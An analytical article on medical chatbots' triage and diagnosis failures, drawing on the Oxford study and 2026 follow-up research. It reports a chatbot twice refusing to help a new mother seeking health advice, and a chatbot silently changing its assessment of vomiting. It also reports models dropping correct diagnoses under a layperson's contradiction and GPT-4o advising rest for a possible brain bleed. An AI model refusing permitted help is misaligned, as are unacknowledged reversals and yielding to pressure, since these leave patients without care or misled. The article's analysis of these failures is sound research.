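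The correction doesn't make GPT-4o's advice safe. A user could have chosen aspirin as their over-the-counter painkiller, and the greater danger was delay. A burst aneurysm can bleed again, and NICE warns that the risk is highest in the first 24 hours. Surgeons can seal the aneurysm with a clip or tiny metal coils, as the NHS's *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* page describes, but only if the patient gets to hospital. The scan that detects the bleeding is also most accurate within six hours of the first symptoms. Someone who took a painkiller, lay down in a dark room and waited until morning could miss those six hours and spend much of the first 24 hours at home.

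### A small change of wording or a missing symptom?

Bean told the New York Times, "Very, very small words make very big differences." On this reading, GPT-4o overreacted to the users' wording. The two messages describe the same illness and share three symptoms, so a reliable adviser should have given both users the same advice.

The other reading is that the first user left out the decisive symptom, much as the gallstones participant did. A sudden onset would also change a doctor's assessment. Bean and colleagues point out in their note on the transcripts that only the second user mentioned it.

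According to *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), advice should stay the same if someone rewords a message without changing its meaning, but may have to change if the content changes. The difference in onset is clearly one of content. "Terrible" and "worst ever" are closer to two ways of saying the same thing, though not entirely, because medical teaching commonly links the phrase "the worst headache of my life" to this kind of bleed. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients interact with AI, told the New York Times that models learn mainly from medical textbooks and case reports. The second user may have happened to use the language of a textbook case.

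By the NHS's advice to the public in England, the missing symptom does not excuse GPT-4o, because the other three already called for urgent care. On its headache page, the NHS tells people to call 999 or go to A&E if they have a headache with a very high temperature, a stiff neck or discomfort from bright lights. Any one of these is enough, and the first user reported two. The NHS last reviewed the page in April 2024, four months before the experiment began, so a control participant who looked up headaches there would probably have found this advice.

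Scottish advice is less clear about the first user. NHS inform's *Headaches* page gives a high fever with a stiff neck as an example of symptoms that need emergency care, but the first user did not mention a fever. The page also lists a sudden, very severe headache, which would cover the second user. Migraine often makes people sensitive to light and can cause neck pain, so it was a reasonable possibility to mention to the first user.

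Stopping there was not reasonable. A doctor following NICE's guidance would have asked the first user how the headache began, and the scenario contained the answer. Both readings are partly right, because the user omitted the most telling symptom and GPT-4o gave poor advice about the symptoms the user did report. GPT-4o had good reason to treat the second message as more urgent, but not to recommend rest and painkillers in response to the first.

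### Random variation in a chatbot's replies

These two conversations cannot show which phrase changed the advice, or whether any phrase did, because the same message sent twice can produce different advice. An LLM writes a reply one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each choice affects what comes next, so a reply that begins with sympathy may continue differently from one that begins with a warning.

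*ALLMTS* (2026), a paper about a system that follows clinical guidelines, measured this variation by running 50 cases ten times each, with identical text every time. An LLM with web search changed its judgement of urgency at least once in 13 of the 50 cases. The paper's own system gave the right urgency level in all ten runs for 47 of the 50, so developers can reduce the variation considerably.

One reply to each message is not enough to rule out chance as the reason for the opposite advice. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that GPT-4o would recommend emergency care half the time in reply to either headache message. The wording would then have no effect, yet the two users would receive opposite advice in half of all repetitions. In a quarter of all repetitions, the second user would be the one sent to hospital. The medical difference between the messages makes such equal rates unlikely.

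Bean and colleagues also had many conversations to choose from. With 600 GPT-4o responses spread over ten scenarios, about 60 would have been on this scenario, which makes 1,770 possible pairs. Even if GPT-4o had recommended self-care in only 3 of the 60, 171 pairs would have contained opposite advice, and some of those would probably have had similar messages. Bean and colleagues call the pair extreme, so their choice is not misleading.

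Mahdi told Science News that nobody knows why the response changed so dramatically, because even a model's creators cannot follow its reasoning. Researchers could still find out which phrases matter by systematically varying the messages and comparing the responses. The two messages differ in five main ways: the onset, the description of severity, the trouble concentrating, the final question and the detail about looking down. Severity can be described in either of two ways, and each of the other four elements can be included or left out, which gives 32 versions.

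A researcher could send each version to the same model 25 times, in a new conversation each time, and have doctors judge the 800 replies without seeing the messages. To measure the effect of mentioning the onset, they would compare the 400 replies to messages that mention it with the 400 to messages that don't. The other four details would be equally common in both groups. The margin of error on the difference would be at most about 7 percentage points. Differences among the 25 replies to an identical message would show how much of the variation was random. Adding versions such as "it reached its worst within a minute" would help determine whether the model responds to the meaning or only to the word "suddenly".

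Bean and colleagues have published their data, so the original messages are available for such a test.

### Other evidence that presentation matters

Larger studies from 2026 confirm that how people phrase a question can change a chatbot's answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments. In one part of the study, the questions in each pair differed only in whether they were phrased positively or negatively. The models received the same documents with both versions, but the phrasing systematically influenced whether they judged that the evidence supported the treatment.

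*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) is closer to the headache case because it concerns what care patients need. The researchers rewrote patients' messages and compared the recommendations of several models, including GPT-4o, with those of doctors. Some rewrites led a model to recommend more or less care, while most doctors gave the same answer as before. In one example, a patient asks whether a week of difficult, painful swallowing is a side effect of treatment. When the researchers made the message sound more uncertain, a model recommended less care than the patient needed. The same change to a message about stomach pain had the opposite effect.

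Wording doesn't always matter this much. The newest models in Xia's study diagnosed almost equally well across styles of speech, so they might well respond the same way to "terrible" and "worst ever" if the description is otherwise complete.

### The ChatGPT Health test

Another test, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), varied what people around the patient had said about the symptoms. Testing began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 scenarios under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, practical obstacles to getting care,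 and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark about how serious the problem was.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. For half the scenarios, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. This result attracted the most attention. The 64 responses came from only four scenarios about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide as a warning sign, then discounted it partly because the patient could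 still speak in full sentences. The 52% therefore depends heavily on one asthma case and is a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies.

In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, including meningitis and stroke, ChatGPT Health never recommended less urgent care than was needed. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light are classic signs of meningitis, so ChatGPT Health might well have recognised the danger in the headache scenario. But clinicians wrote the descriptions of those emergencies, while the first headache user provided only 24 words.

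Misleading remarks, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", mattered in the borderline scenarios. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). In their abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to family or friends minimising the symptoms, but they report in their methods that some of the remarks were false alarms. Of all 40 shifts, including the 8 without a remark, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

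These figures show that a remark with no medical information can change the advice. They give much weaker evidence that reassurance from relatives makes ChatGPT Health miss serious illness, and the effect was not significant in the clear-cut scenarios. The researchers ran each combination only once, so they could not directly measure how much the advice varied for identical messages.

### The reply from Macquarie University

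OpenAI told NPR that the test did not represent the way people use ChatGPT. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), at Macquarie University in Sydney, made a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original prompts from Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the chatbot to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, give a confidence score and ask no clarifying questions. The Macquarie researchers tested how much these exam-like rules affected the results.

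In their first study, five models chose the right level of urgency for 17 new cases 63.6% of the time under the exam-like rules and 70.1% of the time when they replied freely to messages written in a patient's style. The researchers then took one asthma case and changed only the form of the answer, repeating each version 25 times. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in prose, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The headache messages would need this kind of repeated comparison.

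The second study used Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 scenarios, without the variations in race, sex, remarks and obstacles. Six models answered each scenario in four formats. A doctor checked that the patient-style versions contained the same facts as the originals. Two LLMs sorted the prose answers into the four levels of urgency.

| Message and form of answer | Acceptable level chosen, all 60 scenarios | Emergencies undertriaged, 4 scenarios |
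|---|---|---|
| Original wording, exam-like rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, prose answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, single letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style wording, prose answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, patient-style messages with free replies did worst. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural interaction "rescues" the models' judgement of urgency. The exam-like rules also produced the lowest rate of undertriage in the four emergency scenarios. So the second study does not support the idea that those rules caused most of the original errors.

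It does show how much the measured rate can depend on the form of the answer. In these emergencies, every prose answer that counted as undertriage was classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the symptom-only scenarios, the models typically told the patient to be seen that day. For possible ketoacidosis, they advised checking blood sugar and ketones and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. A four-level scale has no category for such an answer. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the prose answers advised more urgent care depending on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question.

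Conditional advice has its own risks. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ambiguous advice can mislead patients towards too little care or too much. Its example is a reply about dizziness that mixes self-care advice, warnings and a request for more information.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in the models' advice from changes in how it was scored, because each format produced a new answer. They also did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which in the original data had undertriaged one of the four emergency scenarios in the basic version, without added remarks or obstacles. Their reviewing doctor did not agree that the asthma patient described only by symptoms had to go to the emergency department. That is one doctor's opinion against a standard set by three, but asthma accounted for most of the 52%.

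The objection about scoring is a weak defense of GPT-4o's reply to the first headache user. GPT-4o advised rest and suggested seeing a professional only if the symptoms persisted or worsened. It did not recommend being seen that day or give specific warning signs that would call for an ambulance.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one where the model can ask questions and the patient answers from a script. For the first headache message, the script would need to include the sudden onset of the pain, and the experiment would test whether the chatbot asked about it before recommending a dark room.

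## Mistakes by the chatbots, and a kidney-stone conversation the user corrected

The best-known chatbot mistake in the Oxford study is GPT-4o's advice to rest in a dark room, but Bean and colleagues found others in their sample of 30 transcripts. In two conversations, the chatbot's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single term from the user's message, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other, although neither was central to the scenario. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number.

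If these were five separate conversations, they make up 17% of the sample (95% interval about 7% to 34%). Each of the two mistakes that occurred twice could affect about 2% to 21% of all 1,800 conversations, or roughly 30 to 380. Bean and colleagues describe these as types of error and give no total, so the true share of conversations with a chatbot mistake is probably higher than 17%.

The wrong phone numbers are the easiest of these mistakes to recognise, because every participant lived in the UK, where most adults know that the emergency number is 999. Bean and colleagues warn that even occasional errors of fact or context could lead users to disregard a chatbot's advice. Someone who notices the Australian number might also doubt the advice to call for help, even if that advice is right.

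### Why more details could make the answer worse

The scenarios included unnecessary details, which participants could pass on to the chatbot. A chatbot that tries to explain every detail may add an illness to account for an irrelevant one. That would explain why two conversations that began correctly went wrong, although Bean and colleagues do not print them or give a cause.

Newer models also add wrong diagnoses to right ones. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated patients with one to four conditions. The models could ask up to 20 questions and then had to name every condition. For patients with a single condition, the closest to the Oxford scenarios, the models named that condition and nothing else in only 2% to 27% of interviews, depending on the model and the source of the cases. They often found the right condition but listed wrong ones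 with it. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it would normally have stopped, it mostly added wrong diagnoses.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, found that new information usually helps models. They split 1,035 written cases, most of them from medical exam questions, into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. Each model could answer at any point and change its answer later. The models corrected wrong answers far more often than they abandoned right ones, up to 10.6 times as often. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time and its final answer 94.8%, almost the same as when it was given the whole case at once.

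The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues' models had to pick one answer from a short list, so a better idea replaced a worse one. In the Oxford conversations and in CLIMB, a chatbot could keep its earlier suggestions and add new ones. Laypeople may also mention details such as the patient's degree subject or diet, while the pieces of an exam case are mostly informative.

### Fixing on one term

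Pre-eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and can also appear after the birth. A doctor might take a mention of it into account. A mention of Saudi Arabia could also matter, because a long flight raises the risk of a blood clot and some infections are more common in other countries. But the chatbots were wrong to expand on a single term instead of considering a broad range of explanations for the symptoms.

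Anchoring is psychologists' term for relying too heavily on an early piece of information. Doctors do it, for example, when they keep to their first diagnosis despite later evidence against it. Several 2026 studies tested whether newer models anchor on what a patient mentions first.

The most detailed study is about emergency departments. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. An LLM wrote 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale after the first four turns, which cover the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points.

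The researchers scored the ratings using a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Large errors lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and reading further did not significantly improve their scores.

Srirag and colleagues deleted or moved parts of the conversation to find out which ones the models relied on. Deleting later turns hardly affected the scores. Deleting the opening complaint changed them by 0.02 to 0.21, and the difference persisted to the end of the conversation. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models had received it. The content of the complaint therefore seems to matter more than its position.

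Three expert clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to give a rating. They tended to wait for the later turns, and all three scored above 0.88, which suggests that those turns contained useful information. Under the same rules, most of the models gave a rating about a quarter to half of the way through, and the best of them scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could list danger signs from the later turns when the researchers asked for them, but failed to use them in the rating. Switching on the models' reasoning modes did not solve the problem.

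Kesmen and colleagues found something similar in diagnosis when they had GPT-5.6 interview patients with two equally severe conditions. Each interview opened with symptoms of only one condition, and GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other, despite instructions not to stop at one diagnosis. In a further experiment, they replaced two of the opening symptoms with ones that both conditions cause, and the model found the second condition in 51% of cases instead of 37%. It could recognise the second condition when an early symptom pointed to it, but often failed to uncover it through its own questions.

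*MTDiag* (2026), a collection of test dialogues, includes an example close to the Oxford headache scenario. A patient opens by mentioning a headache that has lasted about three weeks, and the LLM in the doctor's role asks only questions that would confirm a migraine or tension headache, the same two causes GPT-4o had suggested to the first headache user. This is only one example, and a three-week headache is much less alarming than a sudden one.

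Chatbots can also anchor on a patient's own guess. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the patient with the sore calf opened by suggesting a pulled muscle, and all three models gave advice for a muscle strain before asking anything about blood clots. Another patient opened with vomiting and a guess of food poisoning. All three models gave advice on home care, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The models did better once patients revealed unsafe plans, such as massaging the calf or sleeping it off. Without any special instructions, they corrected these plans in 8 of 9 conversations.

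The newer models therefore still depend heavily on how a conversation opens, at least in tests with scripted or simulated patients. This differs from the failure in the Oxford sample, because a main complaint is supposed to influence a doctor's judgement, whereas "Saudi Arabia" was incidental. Fang and colleagues describe a somewhat more similar failure caused by "lures", striking pieces of information that prompt a model to answer too soon. Laboratory results had this effect even when the models had instructions to wait. A diagnosis such as pre-eclampsia might stand out in a layperson's message in much the same way, but laboratory results are usually relevant to the case.

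None of these studies added an incidental term to a layperson's message, so it is unknown whether newer models would still focus too much on one. A simple test would be to add a sentence about a stay in Saudi Arabia to half of a set of otherwise identical messages and compare the suggestions.

### Twelve of the longest conversations

The mistakes described so far were in what the chatbots suggested. A doctor also has to run the consultation, by finding out what matters, explaining it and making sure the patient knows what to do next. Amelung and colleagues from Heidelberg University and Oxford examined this side of the conversations in August 2026. Three of the seven authors had also worked on the original study, so the reanalysis is not fully independent.

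They chose two of the ten scenarios. For each combination of model and scenario, they took one long conversation after which the participant chose the right disposition and one after which the participant did not, which made twelve. Two expert raters assessed them without knowing which model had written the replies or how the participant had scored. They adapted a method that assesses how applicants to medical school deal with patients, and rated each conversation as positive, neutral or negative on four qualities:

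- sensitivity, which includes showing empathy and acknowledging what the patient feels
- structuring, or organising the conversation so that the essential information comes out and the patient can understand it
- non-intrusiveness, which means respecting the patient's right to decide and involving them in the decision
- non-hostility, which for a chatbot came down to being polite and actually answering

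The original method uses video, and the raters had to work out how to apply it to text. One rater attributed a missing reply to a technical fault, while the other considered it hostile. They settled such differences by discussion.

The chatbots were generally polite and left decisions to the user, but they were poor at structuring the conversation. Raters scored GPT-4o positively for non-hostility in all four of its conversations. For structuring, they scored none of the eight conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3 positively, and three negatively. They rarely saw a chatbot ask well-chosen questions early on, as a good doctor would. Users had to sort through disconnected and sometimes conflicting information and judge for themselves how urgent their situation was.

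These twelve conversations are not typical, because Amelung and colleagues chose the longest ones. Some had probably become long because the chatbot had failed to answer, so frustrated users are likely to be more common among the twelve than among all 1,800. The even split between right and wrong dispositions also comes from the selection. No doctors took part in comparable conversations, so the ratings cannot show how much better a doctor would have done.

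### "How urgent is it?"

Amelung and colleagues print three of the conversations without naming the models. In one, the user describes abdominal pain so bad that they curl up. The chatbot replies that the pain and vomiting are "likely to be short-lived" and recommends fluids and rest. The user then says that this has been going on for a few months and that they threw up twice last week. The chatbot now calls vomiting twice a week "a cause for concern" and advises seeing a healthcare provider, without mentioning that it has changed its assessment.

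The chatbot also misreads the message, confusing vomiting twice last week with vomiting twice a week, which would be a continuing pattern. The user does not object and later repeats the chatbot's version.

The user then asks how urgent it is and whether they need to be seen today. The chatbot replies that it could not find relevant information. The user reminds it of its own remark about vomiting and asks again. The chatbot apologises again for finding nothing about urgency and starts to explain how doctors diagnose cyclic vomiting syndrome, which the user had not asked about. Every participant had to decide how soon to seek care, but this user got no help with that beyond the earlier advice to see someone.

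Another user writes only that they have a pain in their tummy. The chatbot sympathizes, asks whether they have eaten something that disagreed with them or have been stressed, and suggests working out the cause together. The user replies that the pain is bad, lasts up to an hour and seems to follow big meals. The chatbot attributes the pain to eating too much or too quickly, names indigestion and bloating, and recommends smaller meals and a walk. One of its later replies is empty. Only when the user asks about seeing a GP does the chatbot say that this is always a good idea if the pain is persistent or severe.

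The raters rated this conversation positively for sensitivity and praised the chatbot for asking a question before suggesting a cause. But the chatbot included two harmless causes in its question and never asked where the pain was. The symptoms closely resemble those in the gallstones conversation with Command R+, in which the chatbot also suggested indigestion. The chatbot's warm manner did not improve its diagnosis and may have made a doubtful one easier to accept.

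### The new mother

The third conversation begins with a request for urgent medical help. The chatbot replies that it cannot give medical advice and asks whether it can help with anything "that doesn't require medical expertise". The user says it is not an immediate emergency, but they need help with their health. The chatbot tells them to consult a professional or to look at trusted websites while they wait.

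The user tries a third time, now explaining that they are a 26-year-old new mother who feels exhausted all the time and gets out of breath after minor activity. The chatbot answers that these are common symptoms of angina or a heart attack, and adds that women are more likely than men to have them before a heart attack. Within three replies, it has gone from refusing to help to suggesting one of the most frightening explanations. It does not mention that heart disease, though possible at 26, is rare.

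In the next message, the user reports almost fainting and says a friend told them they looked pale and irritable and suggested postnatal depression. The user asks what all the possible causes are and which healthcare service to use. The chatbot lists dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar. Anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells or the oxygen-carrying protein in them, was one of the ten Oxford scenarios and is almost certainly the intended answer. It is common after childbirth because of blood loss, and it explains the tiredness, breathlessness and pale skin.

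The chatbot does not point this out, and a reader cannot tell that anaemia fits better than heat exhaustion. It also does not return to the heart attack, so the user does not know whether that is still a concern. The list also omits a clot in the lung, which a doctor would want to rule out in a breathless woman who has recently given birth. When the user asks whether the situation is urgent, the chatbot replies that this depends on a full understanding of the symptoms and medical history. It then recommends getting prompt medical advice from the user's healthcare provider or an urgent care clinic.

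This user did well to persist after two refusals, add symptoms, and ask an open question about all possible causes instead of only postnatal depression. A sicker or less patient person might have given up after the first reply. Amelung and colleagues also comment on how much persistence and self-control the conversation required.

Refusals like these may have become less common, but some newer models are still weak at structuring information. Hua and colleagues looked for a summary of the main symptoms and the reason for seeking care that a patient could read out to a doctor or a triage line. None of their 12 standard conversations contained one. With the short instruction that also made the models ask questions first, 10 of 12 did, so the models could evidently write such summaries but did not do so by default.

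### The kidney-stone conversation

Some users corrected a chatbot's mistakes. In one conversation that Bean and colleagues print, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms in the renal colic (kidney-stone) scenario, but the user corrected it and reached a correct conclusion. Bean and colleagues also saw other users steer chatbots away from mistakes. They take this as a sign that people without medical expertise "could effectively manage LLM errors in certain cases".

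Users can notice this kind of mistake without knowing the right diagnosis. They know their own symptoms, or in this study had them in writing, so they can tell when a reply does not match them and can repeat or correct the description. But the user with abdominal pain did not correct "twice a week", a mistake about their own words.

Errors of medical judgement are harder to catch. Indigestion was a plausible explanation for what the gallstones participant had typed, and nothing in the reply contradicted the scenario. To object, the participant would have needed to know that gallstones can cause similar pain. It is even harder to notice a question that the chatbot never asks. So being able to correct a misreading gives users little protection against the mistakes in the gallstones conversation or the first headache conversation.

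Correction also works only if the chatbot accepts it, and a chatbot that accepts valid corrections may also accept mistaken ones. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested this by giving models a fixed series of clinical facts and then a wrong diagnosis, attributed to either a clinician or a layperson. The models were prone to abandoning correct diagnoses even though they had received no new medical evidence. In another part of the test, the models read the opinions of five clinicians, and the models' accuracy rose with the number of clinicians who supported the correct diagnosis. The chatbot that talked to the new mother neither adopted nor discussed the friend's theory of postnatal depression.

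The kidney-stone conversation cannot show how often users catch chatbots' mistakes. Bean and colleagues do not report how many conversations included a chatbot mistake, or in how many of those the user corrected it. They also chose this conversation because it ended well, so it may not be typical.

Any corrections users made were not enough to bring the chatbot groups up to the control group's score for naming relevant conditions. The transcripts are public, and about 60 of them pair Llama 3 with the kidney-stone scenario. Doctors could count the misreadings in those conversations and record whether the user challenged each one and whether the final answer was right.

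## Correct suggestions missing from participants' final answers

Participants often left relevant conditions out of their final answers even when a chatbot had suggested them. Bean and colleagues' figures show roughly where relevant conditions disappeared in 100 typical conversations.

When given the full scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. They mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants (65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+), but fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one. In the control group, 47% of people named a relevant condition. Chatbot users did worse, even though the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition to more than 47% of them.

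### Conditions the chatbots never mentioned

The drop from 95 to 69 concerns only what the chatbots wrote, so the way participants handled the replies cannot explain it. A lack of medical knowledge in the chatbots cannot explain much of it either. Bean and colleagues infer that necessary information did not get from the user to the chatbot. Incomplete messages probably account for much of the drop, and chatbots that misread a message or focused too much on one term in it account for some of the rest.

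When the researchers tested the chatbot alone, they also asked it to name the relevant conditions, in a separate prompt from the question about urgency. A participant could choose to ask only which service to use, and a chatbot can recommend a GP without naming an illness. Some of the 26 missing conversations may have contained enough information for a diagnosis but no request for one.

Command R+ scored lowest on its own but highest in conversation. Its internet searches may have led it to mention more conditions. But each model's margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the differences between the models in conversation could be due to chance. Command R+ users still named fewer relevant conditions on average than users of the other two models.

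### Relevant conditions that participants left out

The drop from 69 to fewer than 35 happened after a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbot evidently had enough information to suggest it, so missing facts and missing knowledge don't fully explain the drop. The chatbot may still be partly responsible, for example if it listed the right condition below two wrong ones without helping the user choose.

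At least 34 of the 69 participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition did not name one in their final answer. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 35 participants who named a relevant condition will have thought of it themselves when their chatbot had mentioned none. If, hypothetically, 5 of the 35 did so, then 39 of the 69 did not name one.

The main text does not report how often the chatbots recommended the right service during a conversation, so readers cannot tell from it whether users also discarded good advice about where to go.

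### How well participants chose among the suggestions

Bean and colleagues also counted how many conditions the chatbots mentioned and how many the participants named, on average. Multiplying these averages by the percentages that were correct gives a rough estimate of how many correct conditions participants had to choose from and how many they named. The last row shows the expected result if participants had picked the same number of conditions at random from the chatbot's list.

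| | Conditions per conversation | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned by the chatbot | 2.21 | 0.75 (34.0%) | 1.46 |
| Named in the final answer | 1.33 | 0.51 (38.7%) | 0.82 |
| Picked at random from the chatbot's list | 1.33 | 0.45 (34.0%) | 0.88 |

Participants did only slightly better than random picking, with one extra correct condition in every 16 answers. The difference is probably not due to sampling error, since the 95% intervals around the two percentages (32.3% to 35.9% for the chatbots and 36.3% to 41.4% for the participants) do not overlap.

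Even this small advantage is uncertain. Bean and colleagues separately report ranges for the average number of relevant conditions each group named, and the midpoints for the three chatbot groups average about 0.44. That is lower than the 0.51 in the table and almost the same as random picking would give. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which could arise if the 38.7% is an average across answers instead of a share of all conditions named. Participants could also name conditions that were not on the chatbot's list, so random picking is only a benchmark.

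The chatbots' lists of suggested conditions were mostly short. The chatbots mentioned 75 correct conditions per 100 conversations, and these appeared in about 69 of the conversations, so a conversation with a correct suggestion usually had just one. On average, it would have appeared beside one or two wrong ones. Some lists must have been much longer than average, but long lists cannot explain most of the cases where participants left a correct suggestion out of their final answers.

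Wrong guesses were not penalized, so participants could have scored much higher by listing every condition the chatbot mentioned. That would have produced a correct answer in about 69% of cases. Instead, they named fewer conditions than they had seen. Narrowing the list is sensible in real life, because a list of everything a chatbot has mentioned does not tell a patient what is likely to be wrong.

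### Could the counting have created the gap?

The researchers used GPT-4o, one of the three chatbots in the experiment, to extract any medical conditions listed in the chatbots' replies and in participants' final answers. They instructed it to return only the main condition if a reply paired a main condition with a minor one.

The prompt did not distinguish between conditions the chatbot presented as likely and those it mentioned in passing. Amelung and colleagues print a conversation in which the chatbot advises a user with abdominal pain to see a healthcare provider to rule out infections, acid reflux or stomach ulcers. GPT-4o would probably have extracted all three, although the user might not have taken any of them as a diagnosis. The 69 conversations with a relevant condition therefore probably include some in which the chatbot barely suggested it. The methods section does not describe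 any check of GPT-4o's extractions against a human reader's.

The researchers checked the matching software against 200 final answers they had scored by hand. It missed two of the 48 correct answers and accepted two incorrect ones. It therefore found 96% of the correct answers, but with so few of them, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 99%. The researchers also used these 200 answers to choose how much spelling difference to allow, so the software may do slightly worse on other answers.

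Matching by spelling can match "hemorrhage" to "haemorrhage", but it cannot connect "hay fever" with "allergic rhinitis" unless the list contains both names. It can also confuse different illnesses with similar names, such as "hypothyroidism" (an underactive thyroid) and "hyperthyroidism" (an overactive thyroid).

The software could exaggerate the loss by missing everyday names for conditions, because chatbots tend to use standard medical terms and laypeople often do not. But the people who scored 200 of the answers by hand would presumably have accepted an obvious everyday name, and they found only two correct answers that the software had missed. Even if it missed 14% of correct answers, the top of the interval, the true figure would rise only from about 35 in 100 to 40. The same software also scored the control group, who were laypeople too, although some of them may have copied medical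 terms from the NHS website. Counting errors may explain part of the gap between 69 and 35, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

### What might have happened to the missing suggestions

Some participants may not have noticed the relevant condition. The questions stayed visible throughout, so participants knew they had to name conditions, but a name is easy to miss in the middle of a long reply or in an earlier one. Even a user who reads every word may not realise which condition matters. For example, the new mother's chatbot put anaemia third in a list of four causes. Amelung and colleagues criticise such replies for placing an unnecessarily high burden on the user.

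Others may have seen the name without understanding it. *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, an article in the medical publication EMJ, reports that participants often "misunderstood responses". This is an interpretation, because the study did not measure comprehension. The researchers recorded what the chatbot wrote and what the participant answered, which don't directly show whether the participant understood the chatbot. For example, a participant could copy down "renal colic" and score a point without knowing what it was. To measure comprehension, the researchers would have had to ask participants after the conversation which illnesses the chatbot had suggested and what each one meant.

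A participant may also understand a suggestion and reject it. Bean and colleagues mention aversion to technology and bias against algorithms as possible reasons for the failures, and cite earlier research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. The chatbots gave users some reason for doubt. One changed its assessment of a user's vomiting without explanation, which Amelung and colleagues think may have damaged that user's trust. Science News reports that participants sometimes ignored correct diagnoses, but "ignored" could mean that they dismissed the diagnoses or overlooked them.

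The figures on choosing fit best with another explanation, that participants could not tell which of several suggestions was right. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper about how a chatbot's voice affects self-diagnosis, points out that laypeople are not trained to weigh competing diagnoses or judge how reliable an AI's answer is in their own case. Someone who has never heard of biliary colic, the pain of a gallstone, has little basis for judging whether that suggestion is right. The figures do not prove this explanation, because a participant who ignored the chatbot and wrote down a common illness would also have been right some of the time. Bean and colleagues write only that participants "may not be able to identify" the best suggestions.

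Finally, some participants may have accepted the right suggestion but not written it down. The question began with why they had chosen a particular service, so someone who chose a GP appointment could answer that the pain kept coming back, without naming an illness. The control group answered the same question, so such omissions cannot explain why chatbot users did worse, unless having a chatbot made people less inclined to name an illness. The omissions could still explain part of the drop from 69 to 35.

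The researchers read 30 conversations and recorded whether each user followed the chatbot's recommendation, which should help to distinguish between these explanations. In the main text, however, they give no count and report only that participants did not consistently follow the recommendations. That could mean that a few participants didn't follow them or that a large majority didn't.

The published data would allow a more informative count. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 1,235 of the 1,800 conversations. For each of these that ended in a wrong answer, a researcher could record whether the participant named a different condition from the chatbot's list, named one the chatbot had not mentioned, or named none. Many wrong answers from the list would suggest that participants had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. Answers from outside the list would suggest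 distrust or inattention, and answers with no condition would suggest that participants had not written down what they knew. The researcher could also check whether participants tended to keep the condition the chatbot mentioned first.

### Trust and confidence

Bean and colleagues also describe two less sceptical users, who seemed to treat the chatbot as if it were human when they explained their decisions. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A person's confidence can be a useful signal because people often hesitate when they are unsure, but a chatbot can phrase a wrong diagnosis as firmly as a right one. Scott Lucas of ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, told Science News that chatbots appeal to people partly because they give pointed advice "in a confident way".

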